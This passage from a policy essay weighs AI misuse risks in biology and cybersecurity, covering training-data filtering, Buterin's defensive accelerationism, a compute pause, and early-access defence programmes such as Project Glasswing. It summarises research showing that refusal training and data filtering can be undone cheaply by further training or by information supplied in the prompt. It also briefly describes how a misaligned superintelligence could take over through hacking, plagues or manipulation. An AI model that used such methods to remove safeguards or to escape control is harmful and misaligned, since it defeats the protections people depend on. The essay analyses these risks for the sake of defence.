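or 1 in 500. If AI raises the first figure to 80 percent, the total rises to 1 in 125. Controls that cut the chance of getting the materials to 2.5 percent would bring it back to 1 in 500. But if AI also doubled the chance of success at the practical work, the controls would have to be twice as strict again. Kapoor and Narayanan's case therefore depends on AI leaving some of the physical barriers mostly intact. The 2025 trial supports them on practical skill, at least for novices with the models of that time. Amodei is talking about more capable models, which no published laboratory trial of this size has tested.

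This is why they disagree about open weights. If Amodei is right, one release could put a pandemic weapon within reach of many people years before everyone has protection, which is why the release tests he proposes cover biology. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, withholding the weights gains a few months at most, and the effort spent on licensing would do more good if directed at DNA suppliers.

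Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their essay that American governments have done little to build resilience, because it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. This is a problem for their position, since physical barriers that nobody has strengthened can't compensate for a more capable model. Until governments close the main gaps in screening, it makes sense to require biological tests for the most capable open-weight models, even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right about the long run. Those tests also need foreign specialists, whom export rules can keep out.

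### Leaving hazardous data out of training

A developer that removes hazardous biology from the training data might not have to choose between withholding a model and publishing a dangerous one. The model would still be useful for most purposes but would lack the dangerous knowledge. Removing the data should last better than training the model to refuse, which a few hundred steps of further training can undo.

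Filtering hazardous text out of a model's training data gives longer-lasting protection, but not enough. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models trained without text related to biological threats. Further training on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge, and the models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on hazardous text. However, they could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, so an AI agent with access to a library of papers might get round the filter. No defence in the study survived a combination of further training and information in the prompt.

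Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing, despite the number of steps it takes. This assumes the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model.

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein models, which learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins as a language model learns patterns in text. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. It also worked better on larger models. At predicting the effects of mutations, filtered models gained 99 percent as much from greater size as unfiltered models did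 for non-viral proteins, but only 36 percent as much for viral ones.

Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance on two of the tests and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model. If the cost grew in proportion to size, retraining a model with a trillion weights would cost about $16,000 to $26,000. This extrapolation from protein models to a far larger model is very rough, but it suggests that filtering would hinder an amateur much more than a state. The tests also measured skill at prediction rather than the ability to cause harm.

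The attack requires the data that was filtered out. Filtered models didn't learn much about one family of viruses from data on others, so Maiwald and colleagues see promise in controlling access to the most sensitive data. Most protein sequences are already public, so it is too late to restrict those, but controls could work for experimental results that laboratories haven't yet published.

Amodei considers another approach promising: modular training, which confines hazardous knowledge to a small set of weights that the developer can delete before release. The developer could keep the full version for vetted scientists and publish the version without those weights, whereas filtering would require training two models. Modular training would be useful against a determined attacker only if the deleted knowledge cost far more to restore than the filtered knowledge did.

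## Defensive accelerationism: speeding up protective technology

Cleaner air, stockpiled drugs and faster software repairs protect people whichever AI model an attacker used, but only if they are ready in time. Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is a programme for getting them ready sooner. It comes from Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023), published a month after the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological progress. Buterin agrees that technology has done enormous good and that even a decade's delay would be very harmful. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that companies seeking profit won't find the right direction on their own.

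### Why defence and decentralization go together

Buterin believes free societies do best where attacking is difficult. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he credited Switzerland's liberal government partly to its mountains, which helped keep out stronger neighbours, including Nazi Germany. On the Mongolian steppe, by contrast, people had to conquer or be conquered. When anyone can attack, people accept a strong ruler for protection and may never get rid of him. His examples are selective, though. North Korea is also mountainous and hard to invade, and its defences protect a dictatorship.

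In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) explains what goes wrong if any part of the combination is missing. People who spread technology widely without favouring defence may avoid a single dictator, but they leave everyone exposed to catastrophe. People who favour defence but accept central control forget that the central authority can be wrong or can itself be the source of the danger. He complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. Slowing technology down sacrifices its benefits and lets whoever cheats get ahead. He grants that nuclear nonproliferation has worked so far but doubts that such strategies can work forever.

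He also cites Twitter polls in which he asked whether people would rather see one organisation monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or see it delayed by ten years for everyone. Most respondents preferred the delay in all nine versions, by at least two to one in seven. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, points out that people who follow the founder of a cryptocurrency tend to distrust central authority. This makes the polls weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

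### Four kinds of defence

Buterin sorts defence into four kinds, two for the physical world and two for the digital one.

Physical defence covers large-scale threats such as war. Buterin's examples are satellite internet and home solar power, which keep working when central networks fail. He told 80,000 Hours that most deaths in a serious nuclear war would come from broken supply chains, so local supplies of food and power could save many lives. He is warier of military technology, because the people who build a weapon can't control who uses it in later wars.

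Biological defence covers threats too small to see. Air filters are the standard example.

Cyber defence protects against hacking and other attacks on computers where any reasonable person can tell the attacker from the defender. One tool is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else. A website could use one to check that a visitor is a real person who hasn't already registered, without learning who the visitor is.

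Information defence deals with scams and falsehoods, where people often disagree about who is attacking whom. Buterin doesn't want an authority to decide what is true. He prefers Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users write corrections to posts and vote on each other's corrections. Counting votes would let the larger political camp win, so the software fits a model to all the votes:

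predicted vote = user's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (user's polarity × note's polarity)

Suppose right-wing users have a polarity of +1 and left-wing users −1. A right-wing note, also at +1, gains a point from the first group and loses one from the second. The model counts that difference as partisanship rather than helpfulness. X displays only notes that score high on helpfulness, which requires good ratings from both sides. Buterin reviewed the highest-scoring notes and found that the method mostly worked. But early in the Gaza war, some notes appeared a day late, after readers had made up their minds. He had also heard concerns that Russian-controlled accounts were voting accurate notes down.

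### Differential technology development

The idea of choosing which technologies to speed up is older than d/acc. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", or slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers posed by other technologies. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed this idea in *Differential Technology Development*, a 2022 paper about the relative timing of technologies. They identify three kinds of technology worth advancing early. Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous, defensive technologies limit the harm it does, and substitutes provide similar benefits at lower risk, as wind and solar power do for coal.

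Slowing only one technology can leave people exposed to another. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers a world that delays superintelligent AI while work continues on advanced nanotechnology, which might then arrive first. Delaying all the risky technologies together would avoid this problem but might take more coordination than governments can manage. The paper argues that delaying superintelligence alone by a year could still be worthwhile, because AI is probably the largest of these risks.

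John von Neumann, one of the inventors of the modern computer, doubted in 1955 that anyone could separate good technology from bad. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes his view that the sciences are too intertwined, and that attempts to keep military research apart from open research succeed for perhaps five years. This is a serious objection to slowing one field, but a weaker one to paying for air filters, because that doesn't require suppressing anything.

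Bostrom's principle does not specify who decides what to slow down. Buterin's main addition is that protection must not depend on a powerful authority using its power well. His 2025 essay cites the "freedom tag", the wearable device in Bostrom's imagined surveillance system, as an extreme example of what he wants to avoid. He also offers engineers something to build, whereas he thinks much of the AI safety movement only tells them to stop.

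In November 2026, Buterin applied the same distrust to AI companies that care about safety. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) responds to the writer Scott Alexander, who wants to keep open an option called "Plan C". Under this plan, safety-minded companies would race to build a lead, pause when AI became dangerous, make it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Buterin considers this functionally the same as an openly nationalist race, because in both cases people who believe they are the good guys try to get there first. He asks what would happen if everyone followed that rule. He claims only medium confidence in his argument, and it doesn't solve Alexander's original problem, which is that a careful company that stops may leave the lead to a careless one. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he would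 rather spread defensive capacity, split up model weights and widen access to open-weight models.

### How to tell whether a technology is defensive

Buterin wants tools that work better for protecting than for destroying, even if the wrong people have them. One way to identify such tools is to ask who gains from a technology in ordinary use, how easily someone could use it to attack, and whether it protects its users when others don't adopt it. The answers won't always be clear. Nielsen notes that many nuclear powers describe their weapons as defensive, and that a government could hurt a rival by withholding a vaccine, though this doesn't make vaccines offensive.

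Air filtration does well on all three questions. Everyone in the room gains, including people who didn't pay, and a filter is almost useless as a weapon. It also works without universal adoption. Suppose each infected person would infect three others, half of infections happen in rooms that get filters, and the filters prevent 60 percent of the infections there. Each person then infects

3 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 2.1

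others. The outbreak still grows, but more slowly, and the people in those rooms are safer whatever happens elsewhere.

Air filters are clearly defensive, but Buterin may overestimate how well they work. He told 80,000 Hours that they could cut the time an average particle spends in the air from an hour to a minute. That would take the equivalent of about 60 air changes an hour, while American health authorities recommend aiming for five. His estimate of the effect on disease is more modest. In his worst case, a plague in which each person infects 18 others, filters might halve that number. Nine is still far too many, so people would also need masks, early detection and vaccines.

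Automated flaw-finding is much harder to classify as defensive or offensive. Buterin imagines free, "infinitely capable bug finders" that every programmer runs before releasing any code. The programmer would then have an advantage over an attacker, who can't search the code until it is public. If the programmer had already used the tool to find and fix every flaw, an attacker running the same tool would find none.

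The advantage disappears for software that people already use, because attackers can search it too and can learn from patches that some users haven't installed yet. So whether flaw-finding is defensive depends on who gets it first and how fast they can act. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that code behaves as specified, is more clearly defensive, because a proof that a program has no flaw of a certain kind gives an attacker nothing to exploit. But somebody has to write the specification correctly, and old software may need rewriting before anyone can prove much about it.

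Privacy tools raise a similar difficulty. *Trust Everything*, an essay on defensive technology, warns that a new cryptographic protocol could protect its users while also letting attackers coordinate undetected.

### Who would pay

Suppose a café owner can buy filters for $1,000 a year that prevent $5,000 worth of illness. If $4,800 of the benefit goes to customers and the people they would have infected, the owner gets only $200 of it and has a net loss of $800, even though the total benefit exceeds the cost.

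Nielsen thinks d/acc leaves open the fundamental question of how to make safety more profitable. Buterin appeals to people's values, but safety is partly a public good, which markets tend to undersupply. Nielsen suggests that the world would be better off if the makers of Covid vaccines had earned ten times as much, because companies would then invest more in the next vaccine. Governments could also pay for safety directly. Buterin estimated in 2024 that many useful measures against disease needed at most $5 billion of public money and no coercion, yet governments weren't taking them.

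Some of Buterin's own funding came about by accident. In 2021 he received a large quantity of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, and gave much of it to an Indian Covid relief fund. He expected the fund to get at most $25 million for the coins, but it got about $470 million. More than half went to Covid relief and medical infrastructure in India, and another part went to Balvi, a programme for open-source work on airborne disease, including air filtering, better masks and home tests. In early 2025 Buterin reported progress on open-source vaccines and said that several Balvi grantees had built successful businesses, but he conceded that the leading projects in most d/acc fields were still proprietary.

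Private investors can fund defences that somebody will buy. In 2024, Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people start businesses, set up a defensive acceleration programme that paid founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000. This kind of funding suits a company that sells security software better than one that wants to clean the air in public buildings.

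The clearest result from 2025 came from a two-year prize contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, which ended that August. Seven teams built AI systems to find and repair software flaws. In the final, the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The teams agreed to publish their systems, so anyone could use them, including attackers. In 2026, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview found flaws much faster than volunteer maintainers could fix them, which suggests that additional money for cyber defence should go to maintainers rather than to finding more flaws.

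Buterin doesn't want a central planner to hand out all the money. In quadratic funding, which he helped develop, a sponsor provides a pool and the public decides how to divide it. If donors give a project c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

with the pool covering whatever the donors didn't give. A hundred people who give $1 each bring in $10,000, while one person who gives $100 brings in only $100. The formula therefore rewards broad support, but it also rewards fake accounts. Buterin's revised version caps the subsidy for each pair of donors, so an attacker's maximum gain grows with the square of the number of accounts they control, however much money they put in.

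Neither version stops donors from rewarding projects they have heard of and overlooking the obscure software those projects depend on, a problem that matters a great deal for defence. Buterin's newer proposal, deep funding, asks jurors narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models then estimate the contributions that the jurors didn't assess, and the system relies most on the combination of models that best matches the jurors' answers. This could direct money to neglected maintainers, but someone still has to supply the money.

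### If AI advances very fast

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who expect superintelligence within a few years. They told him that speeding up good technology isn't enough and that governments must also slow harmful technology. His 2025 essay therefore offers two fallbacks.

The first is legal liability. Buterin distrusts detailed rules because they go out of date. A 2024 California bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and by the end of that year DeepSeek had trained a strong model for about $6 million. Under liability, a court decides who pays for harm after it happens, however much the model cost to train. Buterin would start by holding users liable, because they decide what to do with a model, but would include developers and the companies that host models, because they can afford to pay. He would even consider making owners of equipment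 liable if an AI hacks it and uses it in an attack, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

Liability works poorly for the largest disasters because a company can lose only what it has. Suppose a company with $2 billion in assets runs a one in 1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $2 million. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers could pay. Buterin also admits that liability wouldn't restrain armies, which he considers the most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligence.

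His stronger fallback is the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years. Each industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that let the chip run only if it received a signature every week from each of three international bodies. At least one body would have no military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the bodies couldn't exempt a favoured company or army. The scheme wouldn't cover consumer devices.

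How much time this gained would depend on how quickly training algorithms became more efficient. The computing power needed for training would have to halve about 3.3 times to offset a tenfold cut in the available supply, and about 6.6 times to offset a hundredfold cut.

| Time for algorithms to halve the computing needed | Time to offset a 90% cut | Time to offset a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 40 months | 80 months |
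| 4.8 months | 16 months | 32 months |
| 3.6 months | 12 months | 24 months |

Even at the fastest of these rates, the cut would gain the one to two years Buterin wants. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, since researchers need computing power to test them. But the scheme would take years to set up, because the chips already in data centres lack the component.

The value of a pause depends on how people use the time. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper, suggests modelling protection as the yearly rate, λ, at which a dangerous technology becomes safe. If λ is constant, the chance that the technology has become safe after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). With λ at 0.1, a two-year pause gives only an 18 percent chance. If an emergency effort raises λ to 1, the chance is 86 percent. Buterin expects such an effort and thinks a year of it could be worth a century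 of complacency. That is plausible for research and urgent software repairs, but much less so for ventilation in millions of buildings.

Buterin may have changed his mind about slowing down before an emergency. In March 2026 he opposed Senator Bernie Sanders's call to pause data centres and preferred having the ability to cut computing power later, according to Basu (2026) in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*. By November he supported slowing the race to build data centres, according to Francis (2026) in *Crypto Bubble Check*.

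### Whether the pause fits d/acc

A worldwide switch for AI chips looks like the kind of central power that Buterin distrusts. He told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that a global system able to enforce a pause would attract people who wanted to seize it for other purposes, perhaps to stop technologies he favours, such as ways to enhance human intelligence.

The all-or-nothing design partly addresses this worry, because whoever captured the signing bodies could stop everyone but couldn't use the scheme to give themselves a monopoly. Buterin prefers it to American export controls because it would limit every country equally. A government that secretly made its own chips could still gain an advantage, especially while everyone else had paused.

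Requiring all three signatures also lets any one body shut down most of the world's AI. If each body has an independent 5 percent chance per year of wrongly refusing to sign, the annual chance of a mistaken pause is 1 − 0.95³, or 14 percent. Requiring only two signatures would cut this to 0.7 percent, but two bodies could then overrule a third that had correctly spotted a danger. Buterin gives the pause a length but describes no mechanism that would end it on time. The scheme is less centralized than a single AI project run by one government, but it is still central control and is consistent with d/acc only as an emergency measure with strict limits.

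### Late defences, dual use and superintelligence

Buterin calls both fallbacks temporary because he expects that a laptop will be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. Permanent protection has to come from the defences, which may not be ready in time. A two-year pause could end before most buildings had clean air. The case for d/acc is therefore strongest for measures that are useful even without AI, because governments can start on them before they agree about how fast AI will advance.

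Money meant for defence may also pay for attack, because some tools serve both purposes and companies may relabel their existing work as defensive. Buterin has seen such relabelling in the Ethereum community, where he says his proposals tend to lead to 10 percent new behaviour and 90 percent new descriptions of old behaviour. A funder could use the test above to reject relabelled projects, but nobody decides which projects count as d/acc, and appointing someone to do so would create the kind of authority Buterin wants to avoid. Several independent funders with published criteria would be a reasonable compromise.

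The cryptographer Wei Dai argues that AI may speed up every branch of science, and that one branch that strongly favours attackers could be enough for disaster. Discussing this with 80,000 Hours, Buterin replies that strong defence in one field can compensate for weakness in another, as it has in the history of warfare. This works when the defences overlap. Secure software can protect a vaccine factory from hackers, but it can't stop a virus that is already spreading. Nielsen's main concern is "recipes for ruin", simple ways to destroy civilisation that nobody has discovered yet. If they exist, he thinks the only protection is not to discover them, and d/acc has no method for that.

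Misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than people and pursues goals they don't share, is the hardest case. Buterin lists three ways it might take over and a defence for each: cyber defence if it hacks computers, biological defence if it makes a plague, and information defence if it manipulates people. These defences would help against a system only somewhat more capable than its opponents. A much more capable one might find a method that isn't on the list, or people might hand it control voluntarily because it runs companies and armies better than they do.

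Buterin hopes that in the longer run people will keep control by merging with AI through brain-computer interfaces. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, compared this to building an aeroplane around a bird, where the bird would only slow the plane down. Buterin answered that intelligence differs from flight because much of it is dealing with other people, and that AI already learns from what people have written. Neither point shows that the interfaces would arrive before superintelligence.

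In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. If they are right, better filters and safer software would hardly matter, and the pause would be the most valuable part of Buterin's programme. Researchers would have to use the pause to learn how to control such a system, a problem that d/acc itself doesn't solve.

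## Using the delay before a capability spreads

A government can shorten the period of danger from a new AI capability by getting defences ready sooner or by delaying the capability's spread. Supporters of temporary delay want to do both. They accept that open-weight models will catch up within months and that long-term restriction gets harder as costs fall, so they judge a restriction by what people get done while it lasts.

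### The adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer starts when experts can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when that capability is widely available. It can start before any model has the capability. In early 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of helping novices make known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

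She sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. The first is to delay release, so that the buffer ends later. Developers already do this when they keep a new frontier model private, and a government could add to the delay by requiring tests before publication. The second is to get warning of new abilities sooner, so that the buffer starts earlier. Companies can run more trials like those with biology novices and publish the results before the next model is ready. Governments could also ask developers to register large training runs, which would show officials where new abilities are likely to appear first.

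Unlike restriction, warning takes nothing away from legitimate users and doesn't have to be enforced. A false alarm would waste some money, but much of the preparation is useful anyway. Toner's examples, most of which don't require AI, include teaching the operators of power grids and water plants about AI-driven attacks, planning how the economy would recover from a major attack, and stockpiling protective equipment.

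### How much time a defence needs

The number of months for which people face a capability without an adequate defence is

months of exposure = max(0, D − (F + lag + R))

The adaptation buffer is the sum of three periods: the warning people get before a frontier model reaches the capability (F), the time open-weight models then take to match it (the lag), and the delay that restriction adds (R). D is the time the defence needs. If the defence is ready before the buffer runs out, exposure is zero.

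If F is 3 months, the lag is 6 and R is 3, the buffer is 12 months. A defence that needs 12 months is ready as the buffer ends, while one that needs 36 leaves 24 months of exposure. The table keeps F and the lag the same and varies the restriction.

| Time the defence needs | Exposure without restriction | With 3 months of restriction | With 12 months of restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
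| 12 months | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 36 months | 27 | 24 | 15 |

Three months of restriction don't help the quickest defence, which would have been ready anyway. They close the whole gap for the 12-month defence but only a ninth of the gap for the slowest. Software repairs at a well-run company belong in the first row, and cleaner air in public buildings belongs in the last. To close the gap in the last row by restriction alone, a government would have to hold the capability back for 27 months and get every developer that could publish an equivalent to cooperate. R is zero if an American rule delays American companies while a Chinese company publishes on schedule.

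The formula also assumes that work starts on the day the warning comes. If a defence takes 12 months to build and lawmakers take eight months to approve the money, it is ready after 20 months and people are exposed for eight. In practice, the danger also falls gradually, as one hospital after another fixes its systems.

The lag is the least dependable part of the buffer. Toner warns that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Z.ai nearly demonstrated this when it turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 by post-training alone. If an outsider did the same with published weights, defenders would have no lag.

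### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to find useful measures to take during the delay. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. Once a capability has spread, someone may use it dangerously, the use may cause some initial harm, and that harm may have wider effects. Society can try to avoid the use, defend against the initial harm, or remedy the wider effects.

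Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing personal emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping that someone will give away a password. To avoid this use of AI, the company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping its employees' names and contact details off the internet, and the police can deter it by catching people who try. To defend against the theft if the emails arrive anyway, the company can use software to flag suspicious ones, train employees to ignore them, and let only a few people open its most sensitive files, with a colleague's approval.

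If the criminal still gets the files and sells them to a foreign government, two measures can make the theft less damaging. The company can plant false documents among the real ones in advance, so that the buyer can't be sure which designs work. The company's own government can also give experts reasons not to work for the buyer, which helps because documents rarely contain everything an engineer knows.

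The three kinds of measure multiply, because

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage from each success

In an invented example, 1,000 emails each have a 2 percent chance of success and do $100,000 of damage when they succeed, so the expected harm is $2 million. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence cuts the chance of success to 0.5 percent, and remedies halve the damage from each success, the expected harm falls to 500 × 0.005 × $50,000, or $125,000. That is a sixteenth of the original harm, though no single measure reduced it by more than a factor of four. This is less reassuring for a pandemic, because one successful attempt can be enough to start it.

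Road safety is a precedent for adapting to a technology without withdrawing it. In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues point out that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving helped. But cars had been common for decades by then, and the paper notes that societies also took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after they were widely understood. AI leaves much less time to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues want governments and companies to repeatedly assess new risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure whether they worked.

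### Early access to Claude Mythos

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Claude Mythos Preview, is the fullest test so far of whether defenders can use the delay before a capability spreads. When Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, the partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

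The model found flaws that people and older tools had missed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers have fixed both.

Outsiders learned little from this work at first, because partners had agreed to keep their findings confidential. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice* reports that Anthropic relaxed that rule in May, letting partners share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many were in power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors the first group had hardly covered.

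Anthropic announced that expansion in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. In August, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which can also build complete exploits. The forecast may still prove right, since this is only one developer, but defenders who planned on at least six months had two or three. The organisations that joined in April had about four months, and a hospital or water company that joined in June had half as long as the technology companies.

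### Whether the flaws got fixed

By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 629 of them, or 12 percent. GLM-5.3 had been public for at least two months by then, so most of these flaws were still unpatched when the delay ended.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. Its author, Patrick Garrity, counts only 217 fixes, compared with 37,966 findings. The comparison is unfair because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the larger number as every crash or suspected flaw the model produced, before anyone checked it, and maintainers can't patch flaws that nobody has reported to them. The 217 comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which withholds the details of each flaw until its disclosure period ends. That may explain why the dashboard shows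 almost three times as many fixes, but Anthropic should reconcile the two counts.

Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of the findings reviewed by outside firms were real, because Anthropic has since marked so many entries as duplicates. Anthropic counts duplicates as real in that percentage, so the figures don't conflict, but the percentage overstates how many separate flaws the model found.

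His best evidence concerns the burden on maintainers. Security firms had checked fewer than 1,900 of the reported flaws before maintainers saw them, and Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, sometimes because maintainers had asked for unchecked reports. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, says that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, received 45 reports. By early November, 19 had turned out not to be vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. An unpaid maintainer who has to reject about three reports for every minor flaw may reasonably stop reading them, though one project proves little about the rest.

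VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 publicly catalogued flaws and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that the programme worked, and flaws were fixed before anyone exploited them. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know how often attackers exploit similar flaws that nobody found early.

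The dashboard also leaves out flaws that partners fixed in their own products, such as the 271 in Firefox. Early access seems to have worked well for organisations with paid engineers and control over their own code, and much less well for volunteers. Anthropic's $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations look badly balanced in hindsight, because the delays were in work done by people. The $35 million fund it announced in August for open-source security again consists of credits, though some are for automating patching. In October it launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan when they are ready for one, so they at least control the pace.

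### OpenAI's access programme

OpenAI admits a wider range of defenders, at different levels of access. In OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit for a published flaw. It writes the exploit for a defender whom OpenAI has vetted, who can use it to check that a repair works. Even for vetted defenders, GPT-5.5 won't run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber will, and OpenAI first offered that version in May only to defenders of critical infrastructure, with closer monitoring and stronger identity checks. OpenAI meant the May preview to refuse less than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. It released the full version to verified defenders in June, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* describes that version as more capable too.

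The access levels are now part of a larger OpenAI programme, Daybreak. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and warned that defenders had less and less time to prepare. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion of subsidised access over six months. Local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, charities and open-source maintainers can apply. These are the groups most likely to have gone without access in April.

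By June, OpenAI's code-scanning tool had examined more than 30,000 codebases, and human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed. This is far more than the 629 patches on Anthropic's dashboard, but the numbers measure different things. OpenAI's users were mostly fixing code they could change themselves, and OpenAI's total doesn't separate serious flaws from trivial ones.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's programme

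In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing and OpenAI's security grants important but insufficient. They want governments to pay for the defences that AI companies' programmes tend to miss. With permission, experts would use AI to attack the systems of schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and report the weaknesses. Rewards for reporting flaws, which technology companies already offer, would cover other organisations' software too. A federal agency would run early-warning systems and pass on what it learned to people who could use it.

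Kapoor and Narayanan base this on how societies dealt with computer worms, which did billions of dollars of damage. Companies built safer browsers and operating systems, tested their code automatically and got better at distributing patches, while governments left access to computers and the internet unrestricted. Those improvements worked against any attacker, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect spending on resilience now to do the same.

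Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the lack of progress on resilience mostly to how American government works. Resilience needs Congress, several agencies, the states and thousands of local organisations to act, and decades of added procedures and veto points have slowed such cooperation. A president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies, for instance by invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry. Restrictions also feel fair, because the companies that create the risk bear the burden. Even where people on both sides agree, as on auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action.

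This diagnosis is convincing, and it is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on resilience. If the US government can't carry out ordinary policy, a restriction that needs one signature may be the only measure that takes effect in time. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that governments will then face harsher choices each time a capability spreads, so they may as well repair the ordinary process now. Toner is more hopeful because states, cities, start-ups and individual hospitals can start much of the work without waiting for Washington.

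### Large firms first

Advocates of open weights object that early access favours companies that are already powerful. The first Glasswing partners included some of the world's richest companies and several that sell security products. Small software firms had to wait, and their larger competitors might be able to advertise safer products in the meantime.

It makes sense to start with large suppliers because when Microsoft fixes Windows, even people who have never heard of Mythos benefit. Anthropic estimates that, for most of its June partners, a major attack on just that partner could affect more than 100 million people. But a supplier can't fix a hospital's own badly configured network or the program that a former employee wrote for it 15 years ago. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing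 had about 200 members in June, a tiny fraction of that number.

Widening access to the model also makes it easier for an attacker to get in under a false identity. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a partial solution introduced in August, which lets business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest patches without giving the model instructions themselves. An attacker with this kind of access can't ask for an exploit, although a skilled one might learn something from a scan of widely used code. In October Anthropic also opened its more capable models to security professionals at three levels of access. These schemes reach many more defenders than Glasswing did, but the first came in the same month as GLM-5.3, so defenders who had waited for them got no head start over attackers using that open-weight model.

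### Countries with fewer defences

A published model reaches every country on the same day, but D varies by country. With the 12-month buffer above, a country that can protect its hospitals in 12 months is ready in time, but one that needs 36 months is exposed for two years. A developer in San Francisco or Beijing that considers only whether its own country is ready will therefore release too early for many others.

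Some defences are easy to share between countries. Once someone has written a patch, a clinic in Malawi can install it as easily as one in Boston, provided it has a recent version of the software and someone who knows how. Other defences, such as disease monitoring, reliable electricity and emergency services, depend on institutions that take many years to build. A country with few electrical engineers also takes longer to restore power after an attack, so the same break-in does more harm. Places that depend less on computers offer attackers fewer targets, but a government loses this protection as it moves its banking and public records online.

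Rich countries also have selfish reasons to help, since an outbreak that a poor country detects late can reach everyone else. They could pay for monitoring and protective equipment abroad during the delay, and developers could reserve places in their access programmes for foreign infrastructure operators and the security teams of poorer governments. Glasswing's spread to more than 15 countries was a start, but it left out most of the world. None of this requires holding back a capability until the slowest country is ready, which would make a short delay indefinite.

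### Time that nobody uses

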